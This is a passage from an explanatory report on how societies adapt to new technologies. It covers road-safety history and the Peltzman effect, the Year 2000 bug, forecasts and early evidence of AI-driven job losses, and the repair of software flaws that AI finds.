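In most American cities in the 1930s, automation did not leave young women without work, but operators over 25 suffered lasting losses. In the factory towns, total jobs had at least partly recovered by 2019, but displaced workers had generally not moved to better places. A forecast could therefore have been too pessimistic about total jobs and too optimistic about displaced workers, because people entering the labor market can adapt much more easily than people who have already built a career. A national unemployment rate averages over both groups, so it can be low while the second group is still worse off.

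It is less certain how well either case predicts the effects of a new technology. Chinese imports replaced what factories made and closed whole plants, while a machine often takes over only some of the tasks in a job. Imports also hit particular places, so employers elsewhere could still hire. A technology that reached office workers in every city at once would leave them fewer places to move to. The telephone switch was a technology, but it replaced only one occupation, and demand for office workers was growing quickly at the time. If it had replaced typists and secretaries as well as operators, the young women of the 1930s would have lost both the job and the main alternative with comparable pay.

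## Motor cars and the Year 2000 bug: protection after the harm and before it

AT&T took about 60 years to replace all its manual telephone exchanges, but cars spread much faster. Americans had about 470,000 motor vehicles in 1910 and 9.2 million in 1920, and annual road deaths rose from 1,599 to 12,155 over the same decade. Most of the laws that now protect drivers came a generation or more later. By contrast, organizations repaired most of their important systems before the Year 2000 bug, a fault in how computers stored dates, could make them fail.

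### A century of road deaths

*Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900–2024* (2026), the Federal Highway Administration's official series, compares deaths with the distance people drive. The 2025 figures are estimates from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026).

| Year | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles |
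|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 12,155 | 25.54 |
| 1930 | 31,204 | 15.12 |
| 1940 | 32,914 | 10.89 |
| 1950 | 33,186 | 7.24 |
| 1961 | 36,285 | 4.92 |
| 1966 | 50,894 | 5.50 |
| 1972 | 55,600 | 4.41 |
| 1984 | 44,377 | 2.58 |
| 2000 | 41,945 | 1.53 |
| 2014 | 32,744 | 1.08 |
| 2021 | 43,230 | 1.38 |
| 2025 | 36,640 | 1.10 |

Between 1920 and 2025 the death rate per mile fell by 96%, but Americans drove 70 times as far, so deaths tripled. A forecaster in 1920 who knew how far people would drive in 2025, but assumed that each mile would stay as dangerous, would have predicted about 850,000 deaths a year, 23 times the actual number. The forecast's assumptions would also have been inconsistent, because exposure (miles driven) grew partly as a result of the fall in sensitivity (deaths per mile). People would hardly have driven 70 times as far if the roads had stayed as deadly as they were in 1920.

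The size of the improvement depends on the measure. According to the National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates*, deaths per 100,000 people peaked at 30.8 in 1937 and fell by 56% by 2023. Deaths per mile fell by 91% over the same years. The early figures are approximate. For 1923, the council gives 18.65 deaths per 100 million miles, while FHWA gives 21.02. Since 1976 the official series has counted only people who die within 30 days of a crash.

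Progress can also reverse. The death rate rose by almost a quarter in the first two years of the COVID-19 pandemic and took until 2025 to return to its 2019 level. In the first half of 2026 the rate was 1.02, the second-lowest for any half-year, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026). The first half of a year is usually safer than the second, so that figure is not directly comparable with the annual ones.

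### How long protection took

Annual motor vehicle deaths in the US first passed 10,000 in 1918, a reasonable date for when the threat had clearly appeared. Massachusetts and Missouri had passed driver licensing laws in 1903, but other states were slow to follow. FHWA's *Driver Licensing* gives the dates by which every state had acted.

| Response | Year | Years after 1918 |
|---|---|---|
| Every state requires a license | 1954 | 36 |
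| Every state requires a driving examination | 1959 | 41 |
| Congress authorizes federal safety standards for cars and roads | 1966 | 48 |
| New York passes the first state law requiring seat belt use | 1984 | 66 |

After 1966, carmakers fitted head rests, shatter-resistant windshields and energy-absorbing steering wheels. Highway engineers added guardrails, clearer lane markings, barriers between opposing lanes and poles that break on impact. *Motor-Vehicle Safety*, a 1999 review by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, reports that seat belt use rose from about 11% in 1981 to 68% in 1997. Traffic deaths involving alcohol fell by 39% between 1982 and the late 1990s, as states passed tougher drink-driving laws, police enforced them more strictly and the minimum drinking age rose.

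The adaptation lag was therefore between 36 and 66 years if measured by laws, and 54 years if measured by the peak in total deaths. But deaths per mile had been falling since 1909. CDC presents the long decline as a public health success and dates systematic safety work to the 1960s, yet by FHWA's figures the rate had already fallen by 71% between 1925 and 1961. Better roads, brakes and medical care and more experienced drivers probably explain much of that earlier fall.

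Some protection was accidental. In 1974 the government imposed a national speed limit of 55 miles per hour to save fuel during the oil crisis. Deaths fell by 16% that year, while miles driven fell by only 2.5%.

### Do safer cars make more reckless drivers?

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman claimed that the safety features the government had required in cars in the 1960s had saved no lives overall. He reasoned that drivers who are less likely to die in a crash have less reason to be careful, so some will go faster and crash more often. Economists call this risk compensation, or the Peltzman effect. Robertson (1977) disputed Peltzman's conclusion in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, summarizing it as the claim that additional deaths among pedestrians and others outside the car had offset the lives saved inside it.

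Peltzman and Strong, in *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, describe how the idea arose. A research assistant estimated what the death rate would have been without the rules, compared it with the actual rate and found no benefit. In the official series, the rate fell by about 4% a year both from 1947 to 1961 and from 1966 to 1972, so anyone who expected the old trend to continue would see no effect from the new rules. But the rate had risen between those two periods, and rules for new cars protect few people until drivers replace their old ones, so the early 1970s were too soon for a good test.

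Simple arithmetic shows how large the effect would have to be. If belts cut an occupant's risk of dying in a crash by a fraction s, and crashes become more frequent by a fraction x, then:

deaths = (occupant deaths before × (1 − s) + other deaths before) × (1 + x)

Laboratory studies suggest that belts prevent 40–50% of deaths among front-seat passengers in crashes. Suppose that nobody wears a belt, and that 35,000 occupants and 5,000 other people die each year. If everyone then buckles up and belts prevent 45% of occupant deaths, total deaths fall to 24,250 unless people drive differently. Crashes would have to rise by 65% to bring the total back to 40,000. Pedestrian deaths would also rise by 65%, an increase that would be hard for researchers to miss.

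Most tests have looked for that rise among people outside the car, and their results conflict. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some riskier driving but much larger gains from the safety devices. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with better data and found little or no offsetting. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) note that most tests found some offsetting but relied on aggregate data, which cannot track individual drivers.

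People are more likely to buckle up when driving is dangerous, so belt use and deaths can rise together even if belts make nobody careless. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) avoided this problem by using only the changes in belt use that followed new state laws between 1983 and 1997. Belts reduced deaths among occupants and had no statistically significant effect on deaths among other people. When Cohen and Einav ignored the problem, they reproduced some of the earlier findings of risk compensation.

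Cohen and Einav also estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500–3,000 lives a year, fewer than the official estimate of 5,536. Risk compensation is not an obvious explanation, since deaths outside the car did not clearly rise. Cautious people are more likely to obey a belt law, so the drivers most likely to crash may be the last to wear belts.

*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) extended the data to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced occupant deaths by 5–9%. Weaker laws, under which police must have another reason for the stop, had smaller and less certain effects. Most of the paper's estimates show no increase in deaths outside the car, but some that give more weight to populous states show an increase after a state strengthened its law.

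*Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* found that safety changes in Formula One between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. But racing drivers may respond differently from commuters, because they have far more to gain from speed. For ordinary roads, a forecaster should probably allow for some risk compensation but not assume that it cancels the benefit.

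### A fault with a date

Computer storage was once expensive, so programmers saved space by recording only the last two digits of the year. In 1999, a program could find the age of someone born in 1965 by subtracting 65 from 99, which gives 34. In 2000 it would subtract 65 from 00 and get −65. Depending on the rest of the code, the system might reject the record, stop, or drop the minus sign and treat a 35-year-old as a 65-year-old pensioner.

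Programmers could repair the Year 2000 bug by storing every year as four digits, or by having the program read two-digit years from 00 to 29, say, as 2000–2029. The second method was cheaper but only postponed the fault. Nobody could prevent the date change, so if that is the threat, both repairs count as adaptation, most of it planned and proactive.

The Year 2000 bug began causing failures years early. In the 1990s the tills at a Michigan grocery crashed when customers paid with cards that expired in 2000. The Social Security Administration, which pays American pensions, started repairs in 1989. Public alarm came later, partly because of a 1993 article in the magazine *Computerworld* in which the consultant Peter de Jager warned of disaster if companies did not act. In 1998 the Wall Street economist Edward Yardeni put the chance of a global recession at 70%. Others expected power cuts,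 grounded aircraft and bank runs.

The US Commerce Department estimated that American business and government would spend about $100 billion on the Year 2000 bug, or roughly $360 per person. The consultancy Gartner forecast a worldwide cost of $300–600 billion. Part of this money bought new computers that companies would soon have needed anyway, so the totals overstate the cost of adapting.

Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. The Pentagon could not process some spy satellite data for a few hours, and radiation monitoring equipment failed at a Japanese nuclear plant without causing danger. Thousands of British card machines had stopped working a few days earlier because they checked dates in advance. The most serious known harm came to light months later in Sheffield, England, where a hospital computer had miscalculated mothers' ages and given more than 150 pregnant women wrong estimates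 of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

### Successful repair or exaggerated danger?

Many programmers who did the work say the lack of serious failures at the new year proves its value. Skeptics say the danger was never very great. They include John Quiggin, one of the two economists who had criticized the land-price method for treating farmers' adjustment as free. He argued in 2005 that most organizations should have waited and fixed whatever broke.

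The skeptics' best evidence comes from countries and firms that prepared less. Russia, Ukraine and Italy started late and spent far less than the United States or Britain. The US State Department was worried enough to let nonessential staff leave its embassies in Russia, Ukraine and two neighboring countries. None of these countries suffered serious disruption. Surveys in 1999 found that a large minority of small American firms had done nothing to prepare, but there was no wave of small-business failures in January 2000.

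This comparison has several weaknesses:

- **Shared repairs.** Companies like Microsoft and IBM sold the same software around the world, so an Italian bank could install corrections that American customers had already demanded and tested.
- **Dependence on computers.** Much of Russian industry still ran on manual or analog controls, which had no dates to misread.
- **Size and age of systems.** A small shop with a recent computer and packaged software could fix a wrong date in an afternoon. A large bank might have millions of lines of old code that its own staff had written and few people still understood.
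- **Reporting.** Organizations have little reason to publicize small errors, and the Sheffield mistake went unnoticed for months.

Italy is the hardest case for those who defend all the Year 2000 spending. It was a rich industrial country that used computers heavily, so repairs to software it shared with other countries would have to explain most of its success in avoiding failures. Those repairs can't explain why its custom-built systems also kept working, so defenders would have to assume that Italians repaired more than outsiders thought.

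Most likely, the fault was real and large organizations had to repair their old systems, but forecasts of general collapse were exaggerated and many smaller users could safely have waited. The evidence can't show how much of the $100 billion was unnecessary. The outcome also doesn't settle whether the spending was sensible. If the spending removed a one-in-five chance of a $500 billion loss (about 5% of a year's US output), it was worth its cost even if the loss would not have happened without it.

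### Judging a warning that people acted on

De Jager's warning may have been a self-defeating forecast, proved wrong by the repairs it prompted, but only if it is read as a prediction of what would actually happen. As a forecast of what would happen without repairs, it was never tested, because companies made the repairs. Yardeni's forecast is harder to excuse. He put the chance of a recession at 70% when repairs were already well under way, and he should have allowed for them.

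The trouble with judging by the outcome is that a quiet new year was likely whether the danger was real or not. Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that the danger was real and that it was exaggerated. After an uneventful January, the new probability is:

probability of exaggeration = chance of quiet if exaggerated ÷ (chance of quiet if exaggerated + chance of quiet if real)

With invented chances, the calculation looks like this:

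| Where January was quiet | Chance of quiet if the danger was real | Chance of quiet if exaggerated | Probability that it was exaggerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A well-prepared country | 90% | 99% | 52% |
| An unprepared country, otherwise identical | 20% | 95% | 83% |
| An unprepared country that received shared repairs | 60% | 95% | 61% |

The fact that the United States had few computer failures in January 2000 should barely change anyone's mind about how dangerous the bug was. Italy's lack of failures should change it more, but how much more depends on how many repairs Italy received from abroad, which is why the objections matter.

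A forecaster can always claim afterwards that a warning prevented the harm, as some will after any uneventful election that followed warnings about AI fakes. Supporting the claim requires evidence that people changed what they did because of the warning, and that the harm would otherwise have happened. This evidence is easier to get if the forecaster says in advance which systems will fail if nobody repairs them. For the Year 2000 bug, engineers could test such a forecast by setting the clock on a copy of an unrepaired system to 31 December 1999 and seeing whether it failed after midnight.

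### What the deadline contributed

Such tests were possible because the fault would appear on a known date. The date also made delay visibly risky, since managers could not postpone this work indefinitely as they could most software maintenance. Car deaths happened a few at a time, every day, and there was no deadline for passing a seat belt law.

Each computer system also had an owner who would suffer if it failed and who could order the repair. On the roads, drivers, carmakers, highway departments and legislators each controlled part of the danger, and much of the harm fell on other people. A carmaker gained little from protecting pedestrians, for example. But computer owners depended on one another, since a bank that had repaired its systems could still receive bad data from a supplier that had not. In 1998 Congress limited companies' legal liability for statements about their readiness,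 to encourage them to share what they knew.

Programmers already knew how to fix two-digit dates. Finding them all and testing the fixes was hard, but it required money and labor rather than scientific discovery. Road safety researchers had to learn what worked and then persuade people to accept it. American legislators resisted seat belt laws as an intrusion on personal freedom for years after Australia and several European countries had passed them.

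The Year 2000 problem also did not change in response to repairs, whereas drivers may take more risks in a safer car, and criminals look for a new weakness when someone closes an old one. The security flaws that AI now finds in software often have identifiable owners and known repairs, but they have no common deadline, and attackers can exploit them at any time.

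## Forecasts of job losses from AI

Nobody knows whether or when AI will take large numbers of jobs, whereas engineers knew the date on which the Year 2000 bug would take effect. Forecasters disagree about both what AI will be able to do and how workers and employers would respond. Their forecasts fall into four types according to the response they assume.

| Type | Response it assumes | Example |
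|---|---|---|
| Exposure score | None | AI could speed up half of a clerk's tasks |
| Executive's warning | Usually unstated | Amodei's unemployment rate of 10–20% |
| Economic model | Whatever the modelers build in | Unemployment stays below 6.5% if workers can retrain |
| Expert survey | Whatever respondents think will happen | Unemployment of 6% in 2030 if AI progress is rapid |

### What an exposure score counts

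Researchers score an occupation's exposure to AI by going through a list of the tasks it involves. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published a widely used set of scores in 2024, based on whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes:

exposure = share of tasks the model could speed up this much on its own + ½ × share it could speed up this much with additional software

Suppose a clerk's job has 20 tasks. A model could halve the time for six of them on its own and for another eight with additional software. Tasks that need additional software count half, so the job's exposure is 30% + 20%, or 50%.

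That score doesn't mean that half of all clerks will lose their jobs. Papanikolaou (2025), in *Discussion of “AI Exposure and the Adaptive Capacity of Workers”*, explains that demand for an occupation also depends on how the exposure is spread across its tasks. Automatic telephone switching took over nearly everything an operator did, so demand for operators collapsed. A tool that files expense reports for economists takes over one small task, and the economists spend the time it saves on other work. If they get more done, employers may want more of them.

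The economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed don't seem to treat a job's exposure to AI as a forecast of job losses. Their predictions of which occupations would grow by 2030 showed no relationship to the exposure scores from Eloundou and colleagues, though the sample was small. Anyone who multiplies a job's exposure score by the number of people who do it, and calls the result job losses, is making a forecast that assumes no adaptation.

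### Warnings, rebuttals and a model

Some executives' warnings are easier to test than Amodei's. Larry Fink, who runs the asset manager BlackRock, named a group and a date when he worried in 2026 that the year's graduates could face their highest unemployment in years, even without a recession. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, quote him alongside Jensen Huang of the chipmaker NVIDIA, who called talk of AI reducing jobs "complete nonsense". They also report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, who has predicted the end of whole classes of jobs, expected more displacement by now than has occurred.

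ITIF's *Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor* (2026), from a Washington think tank that favors new technology, accuses three pessimistic scholars of treating a layoff as the end of a worker's career. That is a fair criticism of forecasts that assume no adaptation. But although most factory workers who lost their jobs to Chinese imports found other work, many never regained their former earnings.

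*Labor, Despite AI*, by Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues, models a job market in which workers can retrain and firms can change the mix of skills they ask for. In a 20-year scenario where the cost of adopting AI falls by 90% and exposure rises ninefold, long-run unemployment stays below 6.5%, partly because workers retrain. This result depends on people retraining about as readily as the model assumes.

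In *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, the labor market writer Guy Berger (2026) is fairly confident that AI won't cause persistent mass unemployment, meaning unemployment at least as bad as in 2009–2013 that lasts longer. But Berger also expects large changes in who does what work, with lower wages and costly moves for the workers affected.

### What economists expect

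Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organizations, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The economists gave a 14% chance of rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. They gave a 47% chance of moderate progress and a 39% chance of slow progress.

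| Economists' median forecast | 2030, unconditional | 2030, rapid progress | 2050, unconditional | 2050, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual economic growth | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Labor force participation | 61.0% | 59.1% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Unemployment | 5% | 6% | 5% | 6% |
| Share of wealth held by the richest tenth | 73.2% | 75% | 75% | 80% |

They thought considerable progress in AI was more likely than not, but expected an economy much like today's. The most common reason they gave was that new technologies spread slowly, as electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity. Others mentioned an aging population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. Most of these reasons concern how quickly AI will spread or how fast the economy will grow, rather than how well workers would cope with losing their jobs.

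Karger and colleagues estimated that rapid AI progress would leave about 10 million fewer people in the labor force in 2050 than slow progress would. Participation was 62% in February 2026. The economists expected it to fall to 59.2% by 2050 with slow progress, mostly because the population is aging, and their median forecast with rapid progress was 55%. Applied to 270 million adults, the 4.2-point difference comes to about 11 million people, which the researchers rounded down.

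The economists' 6% unemployment looks far milder than Amodei's 10–20%, but part of the gap comes from where they put people without work. Official statistics count someone as unemployed only if they are looking for a job. A displaced worker who gives up or retires early leaves the labor force and lowers participation instead. With 59.1% of adults in the labor force and 6% of those unemployed, about 55.6% of adults have jobs. If participation were 61.0%, as in the unconditional forecast, and unemployment were 10%, the figure would be 54.9%. The economists' rapid scenario is therefore close to the bottom of Amodei's range when measured by jobs. (This combines medians from separate questions, so it is only a rough comparison.)

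The economists' 80% ranges for 2050 under rapid AI progress are wide, running from 1.0% to 7.0% for economic growth and from 45.5% to 61% for labor force participation. When the researchers pooled the individual forecasts, they found about a 14% probability of participation below 45%, a level with no modern precedent in the United States.

Karger and colleagues found that economists who assumed the same AI capabilities still made very different forecasts, and that this accounted for most of the disagreement. Their finding contradicts the researcher Tom Cunningham's 2025 argument that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how capable it will become. It suggests that much of the dispute about jobs is about how the economy responds.

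Karger and colleagues invited almost 4,900 experts to a survey that took eight hours on average, and only a small fraction finished it. The economists who finished were younger, less cited and more often European than those invited, and only two of the 69 came from the group chosen for being well known. The researchers reweighted the answers by experience and region, but this can't correct for every difference.

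### Which workers could cope with losing a job

Two people whose jobs are equally exposed to AI may fare very differently if they lose them. In *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, Manning and Aguirre (2026) scored 356 occupations, covering 96% of the US workforce, on their workers' adaptive capacity. The score has four parts, each based on research into what happens to workers after layoffs.

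| Part of the index | How Manning and Aguirre measured it | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Savings | Median wealth, leaving out homes, businesses and cars and subtracting unsecured debt | Savings pay the bills during a longer search |
| Transferable skills | How closely the job's skills match those of other jobs | Workers lose less of what they know when they switch |
| Location | How densely packed with workers the cities are where people in the occupation live | More employers are within reach |
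| Age | Share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score | Older workers retrain, move and change occupation less often |

They measured how far each occupation is above or below average on each of the four parts, averaged the results with equal weight, and ranked the occupations from 0 to 100%. A score of 75% means the typical worker in the occupation is better placed than 75% of American workers.

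| Occupation | Exposure to AI | Adaptive capacity | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing managers | 60% | 100% | 385,000 |
| Financial and investment analysts | 50% | 99% | 341,000 |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 58% | 30% | 965,000 |
| General office clerks | 50% | 22% | 2.5 million |
| Secretaries (except legal, medical and executive) | 59% | 14% | 1.7 million |

*Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 26.5 million of the 37.1 million workers in the quarter of the workforce most exposed to AI are in occupations with above-median adaptive capacity. Another 6.1 million are in the bottom quarter for adaptive capacity, and 86% of them are women. These 6.1 million workers make up a larger share of the workforce in college towns and small state capitals, where universities and government offices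 employ many clerks.

The figure of 37.1 million is a quarter of the workforce because Manning and Aguirre chose to look at the quarter of workers most exposed to AI, and it would stay about the same however capable AI became. The split by capacity to adapt is more informative. If exposure and capacity were unrelated, about 18.6 million of these workers would be above the median for capacity and 9.3 million would be in the bottom quarter. The actual split is better than that, mainly because people in exposed occupations tend to have more savings. The size of the vulnerable group also depends on the cutoff. Receptionists, at 30% for capacity, fall just outside the group, and including them would raise it from 6.1 million to about 7.1 million.

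### Doubts about the index

Papanikolaou, who commented on an earlier version, objected that the index leaves out housing wealth, even though many families save through their homes. Papanikolaou also objected that it gives the four parts equal weight, although existing research could show which of them protect workers most, and that age has opposing effects, since younger workers switch jobs more easily but have more future earnings to lose.

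A larger concern is that well-paid professionals may not cope better. Manning and Aguirre cite a 2018 study in which displaced workers with a bachelor's degree lost 20% of their wages, compared with 3% for high school dropouts, though other research suggests the opposite. Papanikolaou, working with Leonid Kogan and others, studied American workers between 1980 and 2010. They found that even when a technology raised demand for an occupation, the people already in it lost a little on average, while newcomers gained. Older workers and those paid more than their peers lost the most, probably because their pay reflected skills that had become less useful. Some workers whom the index rates as secure could lose out for the same reason.

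The index also assumes that there will be other jobs to move to. Manning and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence comes mostly from local layoffs, where related occupations stayed stable, and that it may say less about a technology that affects many related occupations together. The formula for transferable skills shows the problem:

transferability = sum over other occupations of (jobs × skill similarity × expected growth factor) ÷ sum over other occupations of (jobs × expected growth factor)

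Suppose a clerk could move to either of two occupations. One has 2 million jobs and a similarity of 0.9 to the clerk's old job, and forecasters expect it to shrink by 10%. The other has 1 million jobs and a similarity of 0.6, and they expect it to grow by 20%. The clerk's score is (2 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.6 × 1.2) ÷ (2 × 0.9 + 1 × 1.2), or 0.78. If AI then eliminates half of the jobs in both occupations, the numerator and denominator both halve, so the score is still 0.78. The formula measures how similar the remaining jobs are to the clerk's old one, regardless of how many remain.

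The index is still useful. It was designed to compare workers, and it probably identifies many of those who would struggle most after an isolated layoff. But it can't show how many people would struggle if AI reduced demand for all kinds of office work.

### Young workers whom employers did not hire

The clearest sign of harm so far comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), an August 2026 update of a 2025 paper, used data from the payroll company ADP on 3.5–5 million employees a month at a fixed set of firms. It found no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. Employment grew by about 4% even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

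Among workers aged 22–25, employment fell by about 11% in the occupations more exposed to AI (the top two-fifths) and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier, the gap by the same measure was 15%. Older workers showed no comparable gap. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than laying more of them off, and base pay barely changed. The declines came in occupations where people mainly use AI to do a task for them rather than to help them do it.

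A 19% gap can overstate the share of these young people who are out of work, because each person who switches from an exposed job to another job counts twice, shrinking one group and enlarging the other. In a hypothetical example, 100 young people work in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs. If ten of the next cohort choose nursing over programming, 90 work in exposed jobs and 110 in the others. The gap is then 18%, although everyone has a job. In the real data, switching does not seem to have made up for all the losses, since total employment of 22–25-year-olds at the ADP firms fell by about 2% while employment in every older group grew. But the sample contains too few shops, restaurants and hotels, where some of the missing young workers may have gone.

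Two other studies support the finding that the harm comes from a lack of new jobs. The Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland's *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) found that unemployment has risen more since late 2022 in occupations exposed to AI, especially among the young. People in those occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, but they weren't losing jobs any faster. The Census Bureau's *Graduating into Disruption* (2026) found that new graduates in the most exposed fields were initially 5 percentage points less likely to have a job. Their earnings were 13% lower, partly because they took work in lower-paying industries.

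Among the telephone operators, and in Papanikolaou's account of 1980–2010, newcomers did better than people already in the job. But the early losses from AI seem to fall on people starting out. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI reproduces textbook knowledge better than knowledge gained from experience.

### Why other studies find nothing

Fairlie and Wu tested something close to Fink's prediction. They used the government's monthly household survey to track unemployment among graduates aged 22–25 in June, July and August 2026, the months when new graduates look for work and their unemployment is usually highest. The rate did not jump compared with the four previous summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't searching for one raised the rate by nearly two percentage points,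 but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

An October 14 analysis of the whole economy by Yale University's Budget Lab found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). An earlier report from the lab, covered by Fortune (2026), described the job market as largely stable.

The Yale result is compatible with the payroll study, which also found no economy-wide losses. The American labor force has about 170 million people, so another 300,000 unemployed young workers would raise the national rate by less than 0.2 points. The disagreement with Fairlie and Wu is more interesting, and several differences could explain it:

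- **The outcome.** A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a café lowers employment in an exposed occupation but doesn't raise unemployment.
- **The starting point.** Fairlie and Wu compare 2026 with 2022–2025. By the payroll measure, the gap had already reached 15% by July 2025, so most of the damage may lie inside their comparison years.
- **The people.** Fairlie and Wu include graduates heading for every kind of job, which dilutes an effect on the exposed ones.
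- **The sample.** ADP's records cover far more people than the household survey, but the firms in the study are larger than average and all of them survived the whole period.

The payroll gap may also have causes other than AI. It shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for education, and some of the divergence began before ChatGPT. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a shorter note on the update, adds that estimates which allow for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the researchers' choices. Karger and colleagues also cite a Danish study that found a similar decline among early-career workers but no strong link to whether their employers had adopted AI. Some other explanations look weaker, because the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues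 still found it when they left out technology firms. AI is probably responsible for some of the gap, but nobody has shown how much.

### Three readings of a small effect

U.S. unemployment was still 4.2% in September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers* (2026). There are at least three explanations for why AI has had so little effect on it, and they lead to different forecasts.

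AI may still be spreading through workplaces. A survey that Manning and Aguirre cite found that 38% of American workers used language models by December 2025, but workers can use a tool occasionally without their firms reorganizing around it. Karger and colleagues gave a baseline estimate that generative AI assisted about 3% of working hours in 2024, and economists in their study expected only 10% by 2030. Fairlie and Wu think 2026 may be the first year in which workplaces used AI enough for its effects to show. If so, low unemployment is weak evidence of how well society adapts, and the harm could grow as use spreads.

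A second possibility is that people are adjusting. The graduates who took jobs in lower-paying industries adapted, and their lower pay is part of the residual harm. If most of them catch up within a few years, forecasts of lasting unemployment are too high. The Census Bureau's result covers only their first jobs, so it can't show whether they do.

Surveys may also be too small to detect job losses from AI. Suppose a survey reaches 1,000 recent graduates each summer and finds 8% of them unemployed. The margin of error is about 1.7 points for one summer and 2.4 points for the change between two summers. If AI had put 2% of graduates out of work, the survey might easily miss it.

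All three could be true for different workers. It would help to check whether the gap grows with AI use. The gap has widened since 2025, and if AI caused the widening, that fits slow diffusion better than successful adjustment.

### Preparing before the losses arrive

Karger and colleagues asked respondents about six policies. The four aimed most directly at workers drew very different levels of support.

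| Policy | Effect on participation in 2030, economists' median | Economists in favor | Public in favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining, with up to $25,000 a year for two years | +0.5 to +1 point | 72% | 79% |
| Unemployment benefits of 75% of former pay for up to 18 months, plus insurance against lower wages | None | 62% | 64% |
| Universal basic income of $1,000 a month | −2 points | 37% | 48% |
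| A guaranteed federal job at $15 an hour or more | +1 to +2 points | 14% | 57% |

Economists backed better unemployment benefits even though they expected them to have no effect on labor force participation or economic growth. That makes sense if the aim is to reduce the hardship of losing a job, which employment forecasts don't measure. They also rejected the job guarantee, the policy they thought would keep the most people in the labor force, so the number of jobs was not their only concern.

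Some evidence supports wage insurance, which tops up the pay of workers who take a lower-paid job after losing their old one. Karger and colleagues cite a 2024 study of a federal program that provides it to older workers who lost their jobs to imports. Workers who qualified spent almost four months less out of work on average and earned over $18,000 more in total, and the program paid for itself. The same insurance may help clerks less if AI affects most office work at once.

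The economists gave none of the six policies more than a 15% chance of adoption by the end of 2026. Some respondents thought governments would not act until AI had caused more disruption. Some economists also doubted that retraining and similar programs could keep up with rapid progress. If both groups are right, governments would act when their measures are least likely to work, which is a strong reason to prepare early.

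Preparing early has drawbacks too, and they depend on the policy. Planners of a retraining program have to guess which occupations will still need people, and exposure scores are a poor guide to that. Insurance against job loss or lower pay doesn't require this guess, and it pays out little if the losses never come. But the version in the survey would raise payroll taxes on employers, making it slightly more expensive to hire people at a time when AI is becoming a cheaper alternative. Karger and colleagues describe other plans, by the economist Anton Korinek and by Anthropic, that don't depend on a single forecast because they match the response to the severity of the disruption, from modest training grants to national investment funds.

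A plan like that needs a timely measure of severity. Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026), in *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*, track AI-related job losses using unemployment insurance claims, which the state routinely collects. Claims should show layoffs early. But people generally need a recent job to qualify for benefits, so graduates who have not found a first job would not appear in the data.

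## AI-discovered software flaws and the speed of repair

Security researchers count software flaws every day, while labor economists still lack a timely measure of the harm AI does to workers. The number of flaws they counted more than doubled in 2026, largely because AI models now find flaws much faster than people do. Whether the extra discoveries make anyone safer depends on how quickly the flaws get repaired.

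### From discovery to repair

A software flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that an attacker could use to steal data or take control of a computer. Repair normally takes four steps:

1. Someone finds the flaw.
2. The finder reports it privately to the maintainer, the company or volunteers who look after the program.
3. The maintainer releases a fix, and the flaw gets a public record called a CVE (short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures).
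4. Everyone who uses the program installs the fix, which is called patching.

Harm depends on whether a patch reaches a computer before attackers do. Attackers may find a flaw before its maintainer knows about it, in which case nobody can patch in time. They may also learn of it from the public record and attack people who haven't installed the patch. A hospital that installs a fix a month after its release is exposed for that month, however quickly the maintainer wrote it.

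AI helps both attackers and defenders find software flaws faster, and it can help maintainers write fixes. But millions of organizations must still install those fixes separately. Patching counts as adaptation because it doesn't change the attackers or their tools.

### A forecast with a condition about defenders

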